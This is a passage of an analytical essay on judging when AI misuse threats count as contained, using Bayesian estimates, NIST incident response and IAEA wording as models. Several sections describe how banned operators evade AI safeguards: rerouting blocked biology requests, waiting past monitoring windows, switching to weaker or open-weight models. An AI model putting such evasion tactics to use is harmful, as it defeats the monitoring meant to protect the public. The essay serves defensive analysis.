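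AI misuse has no incubation period that analysts could use to calculate a waiting time. The reseller returned in days, but a spy agency could wait a year. Unlike a virus, an attacker who knew that a company stopped looking after 42 days could deliberately wait until day 43. Doctors also have a good chance of noticing Ebola because it makes people so ill, whereas a user with a new account may look like any other customer.

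Companies could base a waiting period on their own records instead. If 95% of the banned operators who returned did so within 60 days, 120 days without detected activity would be a reasonable starting point. But those records would include only the operators whom the company recognised, and the most careful ones probably take longer to return and are harder to recognise. The extra surveillance is easier to copy because it requires no assumption about when an attacker will return.

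### Containment and eradication

Computer security specialists use "containment" more narrowly. The US standards agency NIST long taught incident response in four stages, which Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61* lists as preparation; detection and analysis; "containment, eradication, and recovery"; and post-incident activity. Containment keeps an intruder from doing more damage, for example by disconnecting an infected computer. Eradication removes the intruder's software and stolen accounts and fixes the vulnerability that let them in. If a company contains an intrusion without eradicating it, the intruder may return as soon as the company reconnects the computer.

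NIST replaced that guide in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new edition follows NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which still treats containing an incident and eradicating it as separate outcomes.

By this standard, banning accounts contains a threat only on one company's service. The reseller kept the platform's code, customers and knowledge of Claude's refusals, so it rebuilt quickly. Eradication would have required removing those too, which no AI developer can do. A company can search and wipe every computer on its own network, but it has no right to search an attacker's computers and cannot see what the attacker does on a rival's service. Eradication was partly possible only in GTG-1002's case, because the victims controlled the networks that the spies had entered.

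### How nuclear inspectors word a finding

Nuclear inspectors also have to report on what they did not find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) uses the agency's standard phrase, "no indications of the diversion of declared nuclear material". This is weaker than saying that no material has been diverted, because it describes only what inspectors found, and "declared" limits it to material that the country has told them about.

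The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes a stronger statement about a country only when it has stronger evidence. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For 61 others that had accepted the same extra inspections, it concluded this only about declared material. The European Union's diplomatic service later explained that the agency was still evaluating the countries without the broader conclusion (EEAS, 2026). IAEA inspectors drew no conclusion for another 15 countries with older agreements.

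The IAEA also sets deadlines for its checks, and aims to detect within a month the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. In July 2025, when inspections in Iran had stopped, agency officials told the Iranian government that a check of its declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). They did not treat the lack of bad news as a good sign. According to an IAEA statement, the agency's head had already said in June that it could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran resolved the outstanding questions.

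An AI company could grade its findings the same way. For the reseller, it might report "no sign of a return in the records we keep, and no conclusion about traffic with zero data retention". Anthropic's finding about Mythos is similar to a finding about declared material because it covers only activity the company could see.

Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that AI companies lack. They can check for theft by measuring how much uranium remains, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. They also have a legal right to enter declared sites, while no comparable agency has a right to search every AI developer's records. Even an agency with that right could not see what people run on their own computers.

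### What silence proves

Quiet months are evidence of containment only if investigators would probably have noticed a threat that continued. Bayes' rule shows how much they are worth:

P = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ)

Here p is the probability, before the quiet period, that the threat has been contained, d is the chance of detecting a continuing threat in a given month, n is the number of quiet months, and P is the probability of containment after them. The formula assumes that the months are independent and that investigators raise no false alarms.

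Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a threat has been contained, and investigators would have a 30% chance each month of detecting an operation that was still running. The chance of missing it for three months is 0.7³, or 34%, so three months without a detection raise the probability of containment from 50% to 74%. If the monthly chance of detection is only 2%, as might happen after an attacker moves to an open-weight model, the probability rises only to 52%.

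| Monthly chance of detection | Probability of containment after three quiet months | Quiet months needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 9 |
| 10% | 58% | 28 |
| 2% | 52% | 146 |

At 2%, an analyst would have to wait more than 12 years to be 95% sure.

The reseller's return shows how quickly the detection rate can fall. Anthropic first noticed the platform because its filter blocked a biology request. The operator then made sure such requests went elsewhere, so the filter would have had little to block whether or not the research continued. An analyst who still assumed the old detection rate would have treated the lack of blocked requests as much stronger evidence of containment than it was.

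The starting probability matters as well. If only one in five banned operators usually stays away, p should be 20%, and three quiet months at a 30% monthly detection rate raise the probability of containment to 42%.

Companies do not usually publish detection rates, and Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts could not show what share of malicious accounts the company had missed. A company can estimate its detection rate by having a separate team secretly imitate the banned operator. If the team opened 20 accounts and investigators caught 6 within a month, the estimated monthly rate would be 30%. But with so few accounts, the exact 95% interval runs from 12% to 54%, and the probability of containment after three months without a detection could be from 59% to 91%. The real operator may also be better at hiding than the team.

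### Where blocked users go

Displacement occurs when a blocked actor moves to another account, model or method. It can make a safeguard look more successful than it is, because the company that blocked the actor sees the misuse stop.

Pushing a user to another tool can still reduce a threat if that tool is less capable. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so all of it took place on two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave the researcher mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

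The benefit depends on how many people give up and how much help the others lose. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks 100 people who want help with something dangerous. If 40 give up and 60 move to another model that is half as useful to them, the total help falls by 70%. If the other model is just as useful, it falls by only 40%. The company that added the filter would record a 100% fall in both cases.

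To judge whether a threat has been contained, investigators have to look beyond the accounts they banned. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search by institution can find a banned group that has returned under new names, but it misses groups that have moved to another company. Other developers would have to run the same search and report the result, even if they find nothing. For open-weight models, investigators would have to rely on informants, traces in attack tools and reports from victims.

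### A checklist for containment claims

A public statement that a threat is contained should include six things:

- **A named threat.** The statement should say who or what is contained, and which of the four claims it makes.
- **A stated period.** It should give the dates of the search and the date on which the finding expires, because a stronger open model could make it obsolete.
- **A known detection rate.** Investigators should explain how often they would have caught a continuing operation and how they know.
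- **A check for displacement.** They should list the other accounts, models and methods that they looked at, and those that they could not see.
- **Outside confirmation.** Someone with separate evidence, such as a victim, another developer or the police, should support the finding.
- **A condition for reopening.** The statement should name the event that would cancel it.

A finding about an imaginary ransomware gang might read: "From June to November, we found no sign that this gang was using our models. In monthly tests, we caught about 30% of the accounts that imitated it. Two other developers searched their records and found nothing, but we cannot see whether it uses open-weight models. This finding expires in March, and we will reopen the case if any victim reports the same malware."

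If analysts started from even odds, those six quiet months would raise the chance that the gang had stopped using this company's models to about 89%. They would be much weaker evidence that the gang had stopped attacking people.

### Whether containment can ever be proved

Investigators cannot be certain that a threat has been contained, because an attacker may be hiding somewhere they have not looked. WHO cannot be certain that no infected person remains, and its declarations can be wrong, as happened in Liberia. Health officials could still decide when to stop emergency measures, and the surveillance that followed gave them a way to catch their mistakes.

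Analysts can stop watching a threat without being certain that it has ended. Suppose that a special watch on one gang costs $50,000 a month, and that ending it would lead to $1 million in losses if the gang was still active. The watch is worth paying for as long as the chance that the gang is active exceeds 5%. Starting from even odds, a company with a 30% chance of detecting an active gang each month would fall below 5% after nine quiet months. With a 2% chance, it would need about 12 years, so it would do better to spend money on improving detection than to keep waiting.

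If analysts demanded certainty, no evidence could ever end an alert. Governments can do great damage by acting on a threat that no longer exists, as happened after the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

The objection is much stronger for claims about people who use open-weight models. When the chance of detection is close to zero, no realistic period without detections can show that these people have stopped, and analysts should not claim otherwise. Analysts can still test whether the harm is limited. A hospital cannot find out whether a gang has a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server, but it can check that all its machines have the latest security updates and hire testers to try to break in.
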